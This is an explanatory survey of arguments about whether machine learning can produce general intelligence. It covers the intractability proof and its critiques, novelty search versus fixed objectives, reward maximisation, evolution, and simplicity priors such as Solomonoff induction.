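Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof does not show that learning human behaviour is intractable. In the thought experiment, 𝒟 is the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof requires the learning method M to work on whatever distribution comes with the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, provided a computer can draw samples from it in polynomial time. A method might learn human behaviour and fail on these other distributions, just as a machine that can square only multiples of ten fails on 4. The reduction would then fail at its second step.

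The proof does work if AI-by-Learning requires a method that succeeds on every such distribution, and Guerzhoy points out that the paper's appendix requires this. But then the problem is the general one of learning any function that a fast program can compute, which has nothing in particular to do with people. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some of these functions are not learnable. Human behaviour is much more restricted. A record of people's chess moves has to follow the rules of chess, and a photograph of a natural scene has structure that random pixels lack.

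Guerzhoy argues that the proof must be flawed because its reasoning would also make solved tasks intractable. Nothing in the mathematics would change if one replaced "AGI" with "image recognition in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs that a neural network learned to classify well in 2012. Even if that network somehow succeeded at an intractable task, the problem would remain, because the substitution works equally well for telling dark pictures from bright ones, meaning those whose average brightness is below or above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program can do this by averaging the pixels and comparing the result with 128, and a learner that considers only rules of this form has a single number to find.

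Guerzhoy has since revised his reply. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), he lists it as published that year in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original paper. He discusses the dispute in the same work but mentions no answer from van Rooij and colleagues.

### Worst cases and particular cases

A proof that a problem is NP-hard is normally about the worst case. It shows that no fast method handles every instance, but many instances may still be easy. Guerzhoy compares the Ingenia theorem to a mistake someone could make about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The mistake would be to conclude that a given formula is hard to solve because satisfiability is NP-hard.

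Formulas whose conditions each involve only two variables are always tractable. For example, the conditions "x or y", "not x or y", and "not y or z" might all have to hold. If y is false, the first condition requires x to be true and the second requires x to be false, so y must be true. The third condition then requires z to be true. A computer can work through such consequences one at a time, without trying every combination. When a condition has three variables, ruling out one leaves a choice between the other two, and the number of combinations to try can double with each such choice.

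To prove that human behaviour is hard to learn, one would have to show that it resembles the hard formulas more than the easy ones. Van Rooij and colleagues think they can avoid this because Dr Ingenia has perfect data and other advantages, so the real problem must be at least as hard as hers. Guerzhoy answers that they made her problem easier in some ways but didn't prove that they hadn't made it harder in others. Her method must work on every distribution, including those that have nothing to do with people, and real engineers don't need that.

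The worst-case result adds something to the No Free Lunch theorems, because pointing out that the real world has patterns does not fully answer it. A learner may not find those patterns in a reasonable time. In the first case of Perfect-vs-Chance, a short, fast program captures the pattern perfectly, yet no efficient learner can be relied on to find it. Cryptographic hash functions are a practical example. They have short programs, but their designers make it as hard as possible to work backwards from the outputs. Particular methods can also have their own failures, as gradient descent does with some parity functions (whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd).

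### Could the proof be repaired?

A repaired proof would need to turn every Perfect-vs-Chance problem into a problem about human behaviour. This requires a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has, although Guerzhoy says it might be possible to check the connection by experiment instead. Showing that human behaviour is close to arbitrary would help, but he sees no argument for this in the paper, and there is a great deal of evidence against it.

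Another approach is to look for a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can carry out algorithms, including cryptographic ones, so a record of everything people do would include some outputs that no efficient learner could predict from the inputs. Guerzhoy raises several difficulties with this. People have limited working memory, so they do long calculations on paper. If the data includes the written steps, the function may be much easier to learn. If someone removes the steps, the task may become unnatural. In a one-time pad, for example, the sender combines a message with a secret random key of the same length, so nobody can learn to predict the result without the key. People may also carry out only known algorithms or close relatives of these. If the training data contains computer code for them, the learner can use the code instead of inferring the function from examples.

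It's also doubtful that such hard parts matter for general intelligence. People can't work out a well-designed hash function from its inputs and outputs either, but they can slowly follow the instructions for calculating it. A machine that could do the same would match them at this task, even if it could never learn the function from examples.

A repaired proof would also have to account for the learner's inductive bias. Convolutional networks, for example, use the same small pattern detectors all over an image, which suits natural photographs. The original theorem does not need to consider such biases, because it requires success on every distribution and no bias suits them all. A learner that only has to learn human behaviour needs just one suitable bias. In the extreme case, a "learner" could ignore its data and output a program that behaves like a person, since van Rooij and colleagues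 grant that such a program exists. No proof can exclude this learner, so a repaired proof would have to show that nobody could find it or anything like it. In a notice of a talk by van Rooij, the online Dutch studies journal Neerlandistiek (2024) describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make additional assumptions whenever they choose a type of network. Guerzhoy concedes that nobody may ever discover the right assumptions for general intelligence, but says that, as far as he knows, no one has proved that discovering them is mathematically impossible.

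He does not claim that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that general intelligence is inevitable. They set a high standard for that claim, requiring both a tractable procedure and a proof that it works. Engineers rarely have such a proof for anything they train, including the networks that classify ImageNet. So although the lack of a proof is a good reason to doubt that success is certain, it gives little reason to think success is unlikely.

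Guerzhoy has also questioned the assumption that P ≠ NP in arguments of this kind. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is an intractable problem, he argues, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, and he finds the first easier to believe. His argument challenges the broad claim that making human-like minds is intractable, but it does not affect the theorem about learning from examples, since evolution had no human behaviour to copy. He also leaves out a possibility suggested by his own point about satisfiability, that the general problem is intractable but Earth presented an easy instance by chance.

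## The view that a fixed objective misleads the search

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who worked together on evolutionary algorithms at the University of Central Florida, argue that the problem is the score that guides the search, whereas the intractability argument is about how much computing the search needs. They argue that the steps towards an ambitious goal seldom resemble the goal. A search that keeps whatever looks most like the goal will therefore discard the steps it needs and end up with something that looks close but leads no further.

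Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around a person's fingers when they pull. To get out, the person first has to push their fingers further in. A program that scored each attempt by how far the fingers had moved apart would reject this necessary first step.

They call a problem deceptive if a search that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. Often the cause is a local optimum, a point where every small change makes the score worse even though much better solutions exist further away. Premise 2 of the objection is that the score gives no direction until the search has nearly found a solution, as with the silent lock. Deception is a further problem, because the score leads the search in the wrong direction.

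Engineers can sometimes avoid the dead ends by setting a series of easier tasks, but they need to know in advance which steps lead to the goal. Lehman and Stanley expect those steps to be harder to identify for more ambitious goals, and general intelligence is among the most ambitious.

### Searching for novelty

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, had already proposed an alternative called novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour. The program keeps an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. It scores a new behaviour by its average distance from the k most similar ones in the archive and the current population:

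novelty(x) = (1/k) · Σ distance(x, μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the i-th most similar behaviour. If k is 3 and the nearest behaviours are at distances 1, 2 and 6, the novelty is their average, 3. The program checks whether any candidate reaches the goal, but uses the result only to stop the search.

Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why a search without a fixed objective need not wander forever. Many different networks produce the same behaviour, so there are far fewer behaviours to try than networks. They also used an algorithm called NEAT, which starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, so the search tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones.

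They tested the idea on a simulated robot that had a fixed time to get from one point in a maze to another. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest obstacles, and four more showed the rough direction of the goal. A small network turned these readings into movement. Every version of the experiment used NEAT to make random changes to the networks, and the versions differed only in how they selected networks to reproduce. One favoured robots that finished a short straight-line distance from the goal, another favoured robots that finished far from where others had finished, and a third chose at random. The mazes had dead ends near the goal, and the hard maze required robots to move well away from the goal before reaching it.

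| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tried |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, while rewarding closeness needed about 56,000. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness did no better than choosing at random.

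The last row of the table shows how much novelty search relied on the walls. Once robots could leave the maze, they could reach new places by driving in slightly different directions across empty ground, without learning anything about mazes. The results also depend on how the designer defines a difference in behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot's behaviour only by its distance from the goal, so that robots in different places could count as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs.

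A critic could rightly object that the closeness score was just a bad one. Measuring distance along the open corridors, instead of in a straight line through the walls, would have stopped dead ends from scoring well. But an engineer must already know the route to write such a score, and nobody knows the route to general intelligence.

The result of another of their experiments is harder to blame on a badly chosen score. They evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, and one search scored the controllers by how far the robot walked in 15 seconds, which was the actual goal. Over 50 runs, the best controllers averaged 2.88 metres with this score and 4.04 metres with novelty search. Early attempts at a stepping rhythm usually made the robot fall over, so the search that used the distance score discarded them. However, novelty search had a smaller advantage here than in the hard maze,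 and both experiments used evolutionary search on small networks, so they do not show how often gradient descent has the same problem in a network with billions of parameters.

For general intelligence, it also matters whether the skills carry over to new tasks. In *Novelty search creates robots with general skills for exploration*, Velez and Clune (2014) moved networks that had solved the hard maze into a new one and measured how much of it they covered. One of the comparisons was with networks from an objective-driven algorithm. They concluded that novelty search produces general exploration skills, but exploring another maze is still a narrow kind of generality.

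### Two networks that draw the same skull

Novelty search also produced smaller networks on the medium maze. Its successful networks had about 25 connections on average, compared with about 67 when the score was closeness to the goal. Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley suggest in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that a fixed objective can leave a network badly organised even when the search succeeds.

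They studied networks that each draw a single picture. A network takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre and returns a colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture, so the picture is a complete record of what the network does. A researcher can draw each neuron's output in the same way to see how the picture builds up.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more favourites, and NEAT made new variants of them. Visitors could publish a result for others to continue from. The site set no target, and over many generations different lines of descent led to pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

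Kumar and colleagues converted each of these three networks into a standard layered form without changing what it calculates. They then trained a network with the same layers, starting from random parameters, to reproduce the picture by gradient descent. After 100,000 steps, the trained network's skull looked identical to the original.

The two skull networks had very different internal structures. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves did not match until the final layer. Changing a single parameter in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas such changes in the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

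They call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one idea, such as the shape of half a skull, in several unconnected places, and entangled because features that should vary separately affect one another. They also checked whether the trained network had a tidy structure spread across combinations of neurons. The main patterns of variation in each layer were only slightly tidier, and changing random combinations of parameters still wrecked the picture.

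The objective measured only pixel error, so it gave no reason to favour either network. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case, in which two representations can match on every observation but differ under intervention. Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery made the difference. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between the 20th and 36th generations, long before anything looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. The network trained by gradient descent had the skull as its target from the start and learned the two sides separately.

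This demonstration is striking but small. Each network was trained on the whole of a single picture, so it had no unfamiliar cases to handle, and a tidier network would not have scored any better. A language model learns from a vast number of related examples, and using one procedure for many of them may reduce its loss. Kumar and colleagues propose training a network on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it begins to use a shared representation of their symmetry. They say more examples might instead improve the score while making the representation more fractured.

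The networks being compared also differ in several ways. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew, while the trained ones had a fixed size. Some evidence suggests that the objective matters more than the algorithm. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier study by Brian Woolley and Stanley in which NEAT evolved networks to match Picbreeder pictures, and these networks became much larger than the originals. But people chose the pictures on Picbreeder, and people notice and like symmetry, so some of the order in its networks probably came from their choices. Picbreeder shows that a well-organised network can exist, but it isn't a method for reaching a chosen goal, since no one set out to make the skull.

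Kumar and colleagues see hints of the same problem in language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 each time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 got such sums right. It may have learned one general way of adding, or just enough separate tricks to cover more cases, and correct answers don't show which. Old models' mistakes are therefore weak evidence about newer ones, and researchers would need to look inside the newer models to test the idea. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that everything trained by gradient descent must be fractured, and they accept that larger models, other designs or more data may help.

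### Tricks instead of insight

The usual wording of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A school that wants better exam results may drill its pupils on past papers, which makes the results a worse measure of what the pupils understand. Holloway, in Mind Matters, bases his case against objective functions on a stronger version of the law, in which the measure "loses all information". He says evolved programs tend towards "quick hacks instead of fundamental insights".

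The law is a good reason to expect trouble when the measure and the goal diverge, as they did in the hard maze. It has much less force when they are the same, as in the board game Go, where a trick that reliably beats strong opponents is good play. Nobody has a usable measure that is identical to general intelligence, so the law supports premise 3 as a warning. But it doesn't show how large the gap between measure and goal is for any particular objective, or that a system must exploit it before learning anything general.

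Holloway also rejects Lehman and Stanley's remedy of making novelty the objective. He says this cannot work either, because of limits that follow from Turing's halting problem and Kolmogorov complexity (the shortest-program length K in Legg and Hutter's formula). In Mind Matters' *Evolution And Artificial Intelligence Face The Same Basic Problem*, he adds that running a deterministic program cannot increase its net information.

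This is roughly right in the technical sense, but it isn't enough to support his conclusion. Apart from the random numbers the program uses, the rules of Go and a training program give a short description of any strategy the program produces from those rules. By this measure, the strategy contains almost no new information. But people had known the rules for centuries without finding the strategy, and they could still learn a great deal from it. A system that trains on data also takes in information from outside.

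Holloway believes humans are the only known source of fundamental insights and recommends keeping people involved in the search. Picbreeder fits that advice better than it fits the idea that open-ended search needs no guidance.

### "Reward is enough"

The most direct challenge to premise 3 came from four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". They were writing about reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward at each step. The agent learns by trial and error to increase its total reward. Engineers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models.

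Silver and colleagues argue that a simple goal in a complicated world requires many abilities. A squirrel that wants only to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to store them, remember the places, and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. Another of their examples is an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, invent new technology, or set up a company. They therefore expect that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities, and that engineers would not need to find a special reward for intelligence.

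This argument depends mostly on the environment. In a world of nothing but pebbles on a flat floor, earning the same reward would require very little intelligence. Silver and colleagues hypothesise that in the natural world, unlike in chess, there is no easier way to get a high score than general intelligence.

Their argument is also mainly about what the best-scoring behaviour would look like, while Lehman and Stanley are concerned with whether a search will find it. A robot must steer round walls to reach the goal in the hard maze, so maximising the reward requires that ability, but the search that rewarded closeness still failed in 37 of 40 runs. Similarly, an agent might become very good at picking up pebbles by hand and never learn to use a vehicle, because it would collect fewer pebbles in its first attempts at driving.

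Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that powerful agents in rich environments will, in practice, learn general intelligence. They don't guarantee how much experience this would take, and they accept that someone could construct environments where learning fails. They suggest that agents can fill the gaps between rewards by learning to predict future rewards or observations. They also accept that an agent may need some knowledge before it has any experience. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly argue that a learner cannot acquire its first preference by learning.

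They do not defend every fixed objective. They say that prediction alone cannot be enough for goal-directed intelligence, because it provides no principle for choosing actions. Imitating people may also limit a system to what people already do. On their view, a language model trained only to predict text would fall short of goal-directed intelligence even if its loss were as low as possible.

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that it is supported by stories consistent with it rather than specific evidence. His complaint has some merit, since one can describe almost any behaviour after the fact as maximising some reward. Silver and colleagues recognise the problem and say they are making the stronger claim that the abilities would arise from many ordinary rewards that nobody had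 designed to produce them. That claim is testable, but the examples of squirrels and pebbles only illustrate it. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that reward maximisation fails to explain many of the abilities Silver and colleagues list, including language, generalisation and imitation.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues accept more of the framework, but in their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), they dispute that the reward can be a single number. Silver and colleagues had said that one number can represent a weighted combination of aims, and had treated methods with several separate objectives as solutions to special cases. The disagreement matters if the right balance between aims changes. Suppose a delivery robot gains 1 point for each parcel and loses 50 for each collision. Its total does not record whether a low score came from slow deliveries or crashes, and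 if its owners later raise the penalty for a collision to 500, it may have to learn a different way of driving. With separate scores for deliveries and collisions, it could keep track of both.

This objection to using one number does not rule out fixed objectives, because engineers can specify two scores in advance as easily as one. Lehman and Stanley note that using several scores may help a search that is stuck on one objective make progress on another, but that the search can still reach a dead end. In a later post, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) applied the argument against a single number to aligned systems, meaning those that act as people intend.

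### A fixed rule with a moving opponent

Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the end of each game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned them together and found new openings. It also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi by the same method.

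In self-play, the scoring rule stays fixed but the task changes, because the opponent starts as a beginner too and improves along with the player. The intermediate opponents serve as the stepping stones, and nobody has to design them. Suppose each new version beats the one before it in 60 per cent of games, or at odds of 1.5 to 1. If these odds multiply from one version to the next, the tenth successor would beat the original about 98 per cent of the time. Yet each version's average reward against an equally strong copy of itself would still be zero.

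Novelty search also uses a rule fixed in advance, but a behaviour that scores well the first time scores badly once the archive contains others like it. Lehman and Stanley's results are therefore strongest as evidence against objectives that always give the same behaviour the same score. They are much weaker evidence against fixed objectives if "fixed" means only that the rule doesn't change.

Self-play can also fail to produce improvement. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous version every time without getting any better, because the odds of beating each version don't multiply into higher odds of beating earlier ones. Lehman and Stanley describe similar failures in coevolution, where evolving programs compete with one another. Some contests cycle, some settle at a mediocre level, and in others one side gets so far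 ahead that neither can learn any more from the other.

Go also has exact rules and an undisputed winner, which most human activities lack. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are far narrower than the natural world. The AlphaZero network that plays Go can no more hold a conversation than Deep Blue could. Self-play therefore shows how a fixed rule can keep producing harder tasks, but not that these tasks will lead to general intelligence.

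### Evolution as a precedent

Both sides cite evolution, the one process that has produced general intelligence, as support. Silver and colleagues describe natural selection as maximising fitness, with reproductive success as a possible reward. Lehman and Stanley describe evolution as a search with no final objective that keeps producing new forms. They cite biologists, including Stephen Jay Gould and Michael Lynch, who think that complexity increased mainly as a by-product of random change and that selection sometimes held it back. This view is controversial among biologists.

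The two descriptions can be reconciled. The rule has stayed the same for billions of years: variants that leave more descendants become more common. But the traits that achieve this depend on climate, food and other organisms, which all keep changing. A thicker shell helps until predators evolve stronger jaws. SE Gyges therefore calls fitness a moving target. Being different can also be an advantage, because an unusual organism may find a way of life with little competition.

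Evolution is a serious problem for the objection as it stands. It had no measure of intelligence, its mutations were random and it did not calculate gradients, yet it produced people. Evolution is more like self-play than like training a network on a fixed collection of text, which doesn't change in response to what the network learns. Evolution also had help from learning within each lifetime, which can make good genes easier for selection to find, as Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed in a simulation.

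An objector may doubt that random mutation and selection could have done it. The French mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger raised this doubt in 1966 at a symposium at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia. According to Holloway's account for Mind Matters, Schützenberger compared DNA to a simple language and could not see how random changes to it would match the complexity of the living world. He noted that one wrong character can stop a computer program from working, a point Holloway illustrates with his word game. Holloway reports that Schützenberger also asked how a mechanical process with no direct insight into its surroundings, such as an AI program, could learn anything from them beyond what its programmers had put in.

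The reply is that selection isn't random, even though mutation is. When a variant dies out because it cannot cope with its surroundings, the surviving population carries some information about those surroundings. Mutations also alter parts that already work. SE Gyges cites the proteins that let people see red and green, which are about 96 per cent similar. Either one would be extremely unlikely to form from nothing, but it takes fairly few changes to turn one into the other. Hands and feet likewise have much the same bones in slightly different arrangements.

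A genome can contain two copies of a gene, so mutations can alter one while the other keeps working. The word game doesn't allow this, because a player who has to turn TRANSMUTATION into PERAMBULATION has no spare copy of the word. The comparison with computer programs is also a poor fit for neural networks, because a small change to one parameter usually changes the output only slightly.

Variation may favour some forms even before selection acts. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston et al., 2022) argues that random mutations produce simple and symmetrical forms much more often than complicated ones, because a simple form needs fewer specific instructions and so more genetic sequences produce it. The paper reports this pattern in protein complexes, RNA structures and a model gene network. This is evidence that evolution does not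 sample all possible forms equally, but it does not show a bias towards intelligence, since a brain is not a simple form.

These replies make it believable that evolution produced human intelligence, but not that it was likely to. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, warn that people would see a success on their own planet however rare such successes were. Whether evolution produces intelligent life on one suitable planet in ten or one in 10^20, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it did, provided the universe is large enough to contain such planets in either case. Our own evolutionary history therefore does not settle which rate is correct. The objector can accept that evolution produced general intelligence and still say that it did so by luck.

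Philosophers disagree about how to reason from the fact of one's own existence. One rule that Shulman and Bostrom discuss gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. This rule would favour the view that intelligence evolves easily, but others would not.

Evidence from other species depends less on this dispute. Octopuses can solve problems and remember the solutions, although their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system at most. Humans could have existed without clever octopuses, so human existence did not guarantee that there would be any to find. This suggests that a fair amount of intelligence can evolve from simple beginnings more than once. But human-level intelligence has appeared on Earth only in the human lineage, where people were bound to observe it.

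## The view that learner and world share a preference for simple patterns

Random mutation seems to produce simple forms more often than complicated ones, and Ebtekar and colleagues propose that learners should likewise start out favouring short programs over long ones. But a starting preference can also do harm, as it did to the imaginary creatures that favoured the cubic. A preference for simplicity helps only if the patterns a learner meets also tend to be simple. People who hold this view think that those patterns do tend to be simple, and that neural networks already favour simple patterns. Testing either claim requires a measure of simplicity.

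### Description length

Compare two strings of 20 bits:

- 01010101010101010101
- 01101110010100001011

You can describe the first as "01 ten times". If the second came from tossing a coin, it probably has no description much shorter than a list of the tosses. The difference grows with length. A program needs only a few dozen characters to print 01 half a million times, but it needs about a million bits to print the results of a million coin tosses.

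The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs it. Most strings have close to the maximum complexity for their length, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs of n−k bits or fewer. So the share of n-bit strings that have a program at least k bits shorter is below 2^(1−k). For k = 20, this bound is about two strings in a million, whatever their length.

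The same count applies to functions. A yes-or-no function of ten bits can be written as a string of 1,024 answers, and of the 2^1024 such functions, fewer than 2^101 have a program of 100 bits or less. The uniform average in the No Free Lunch theorem is therefore almost entirely over functions with no pattern to find. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that this is why learning fails in the theorem, and that real problems do have patterns.

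### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff used program length to define a method of prediction, which Leonid Levin later made mathematically rigorous. Imagine choosing a program by tossing a coin for each of its bits. A particular program of 12 bits comes up with probability 2^(−12), or 1 in 4,096, and each extra bit halves the chance. Solomonoff induction uses these probabilities as its prior. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the resulting probability of a string x as

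M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The probability that the next bit is 0 is M(x0) / M(x), where x0 means x followed by a 0.

Suppose the data so far are 0101010101 and only two programs fit them: a 12-bit program that repeats 01 forever, and a 20-bit program that prints only 1s after the tenth bit. The shorter program has 256 times the weight, so the next bit is 0 with probability 256/257, or 99.6 per cent. In fact infinitely many programs fit any data, but the calculation is the same.

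One can also write M as a weighted mixture of predictors, which are programs that give a probability for every next bit. This form makes it easy to prove how well the method predicts. The proof uses log loss as its measure of error, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. The loss is 0 bits if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was 1/2, and 2 bits if it was 1/4. The losses over a whole sequence x add up to −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to x.

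Let predictor i have weight wᵢ and give x the probability νᵢ(x).

1. M(x) is the sum of all the terms wⱼ · νⱼ(x). None is negative, so M(x) ≥ wᵢ · νᵢ(x).
2. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives: loss of the mixture ≤ loss of predictor i + log₂(1/wᵢ).
3. If the predictor's program has ℓ bits and its weight is 2^(−ℓ), the last term equals ℓ.

So over a sequence of any length, the mixture loses at most ℓ bits more than a predictor with a program of ℓ bits. For example, if a 1,000-bit program predicts a million-bit sequence perfectly, the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits in total, while guessing at random would lose a million. The mixture loses at least 1 bit each time it gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times.

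The bound holds even if an adversary picks the sequence, but it only limits how much worse the mixture can do than a short program. No short program does well on a million coin tosses, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the mixture will do well either.

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter (2011) argue that this framework resolves many old puzzles about inductive reasoning. Tom Sterkenburg (2026) is more sceptical in *Solomonoff Induction*. One of his points is that the proof works for any positive weights, so the guarantee comes from including every program and not from favouring short ones. Because the weights can add up to no more than 1, any scheme must give tiny weights to nearly all of the infinitely many programs, but the proof doesn't require the programs with larger weights to be short.

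### Why no computer can run it

Calculating M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs will ever output x. Some programs run for ever without printing another bit, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all of them. A computer can estimate M(x) by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and the estimate will rise towards the true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, and the ratio can go up or down, so there is no way to tell how close it is to the correct value.

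Another way of calculating M would not help, because no computable predictor can do everything that M does. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build an infinite sequence that defeats it by calculating the predictor's probabilities at each step and choosing a bit to which it gave one half or less. The predictor then loses at least 1 bit at every step. Yet the sequence has a simple rule, namely the predictor's own program plus an instruction to do the opposite, and a second predictor that used this rule would lose nothing. Mixing the two predictors only creates a new computable predictor, which another sequence defeats in the same way.

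Every learner that a computer can run therefore cannot learn to predict some orderly sequences. If human predictions come from a computation, the same is true of people.

Solomonoff induction can be approximated, but only with a great deal of computation. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an approximation that runs all programs in parallel and gives a share of 2^(−n) of its time to those that begin with a particular n bits. It competes with every fast, short predictor, but the extra running time grows exponentially with the predictor's length. For a program of 100 bits, the equivalent of about a dozen letters of text, the slowdown could be a factor of around 10^30. Solomonoff induction therefore answers the No Free Lunch theorem on learning but not the intractability argument.

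### Evidence that real data are simple

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether the data engineers use have short descriptions. Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, but the combined size of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it is an upper limit. They compressed collections of Amazon reviews and recorded speech with an ordinary compression program, then shuffled each collection and compressed it again. The difference between the two compressed sizes shows how much of the saving depends on the order of the data.

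| Data | Compressed size | Compressed size after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 393.2 MB | 836.7 MB |
| Recorded speech | 8.36 GB | 9.69 GB |

The original order made the text 53 per cent smaller and the speech 14 per cent smaller. If the reviews had been drawn at random from all possible files of their size, the chance of compressing them this far would have been less than 1 in 10^1,292,913,987.

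This shows only that the inputs are orderly. A network that classifies photographs has to learn their labels, which could be arbitrary even if the photographs are orderly. So Goldblum and colleagues also compressed the labels, using trained networks. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, a suitable code can store that label in about 0.15 bits. At that rate, 10,000 yes-or-no labels take about 1,520 bits instead of 10,000. Recovering the labels also requires the network, which might add 5,000 bits when compressed, but the total of 6,520 is still smaller than 10,000.

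The method saved space on two standard collections of small images and on most of a varied set of tabular datasets. It would have failed with random labels. Goldblum and colleagues prove that no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing on a large enough dataset with random labels.

### Do networks share the preference?

Goldblum and colleagues then took convolutional networks, whose design suits photographs, and trained them on tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. They turned each row of a table into a small image, with one pixel per entry. The networks predicted well even though neighbouring pixels had no special relationship, which made the assumptions built into the networks useless or harmful.

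A theorem links this success to simplicity. If the compressed classifier takes up K bits and has learned from n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((K · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With K = 4,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.12, so the error rate on new cases is at most 12 percentage points higher than on the training cases. The formula does not include the number of parameters, so even a huge network can have a low error limit if training finds parameter values that compress well. For the networks trained on tables, Goldblum and colleagues report that the limit was close to the measured error, so simplicity alone accounted for most of the networks' success.

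The formula is consistent with Wolpert's theorem because it covers new cases from the same source as the training data, which can include repeats, while his theorem counts only inputs the learner has never seen. The formula does not guarantee that a simple classifier with low training error exists, though one did in these experiments. People had collected the tables for machine learning, presumably because they expected the labels to be predictable, so the tables are not a fair sample of everything in the world, though they may be a reasonable sample of what people find worth predicting.

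Language models provided another test. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from small formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula for it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose, much as it does under the Solomonoff prior, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly. But GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its vast training text.

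Goldblum and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-2, an earlier model, with random parameters and no training. They generated 100,000 strings of 100 bits from each version and measured each string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated.

| Source of the strings | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
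| Trained GPT-2, smallest | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest | 46.34 |

The untrained models differ from chance by less than 0.5 per cent. With so many samples, the difference is certainly real, but nearly all of the preference in the trained models came from training.

The average may understate the untrained models' bias towards simple strings, because such strings are so rare. If 1 string in 270 were all zeros or all ones and the rest were uniformly random, the average would fall by the same 0.36, but a fair coin would produce such a string about twice in 2^100 attempts. In a separate test with strings of 10 bits, the untrained models produced simple strings far more often than complicated ones and predicted the next bit of a simple string better than chance. However, repetition is a very limited kind of simplicity, so a tendency to repeat falls far short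 of a general bias towards short programs.

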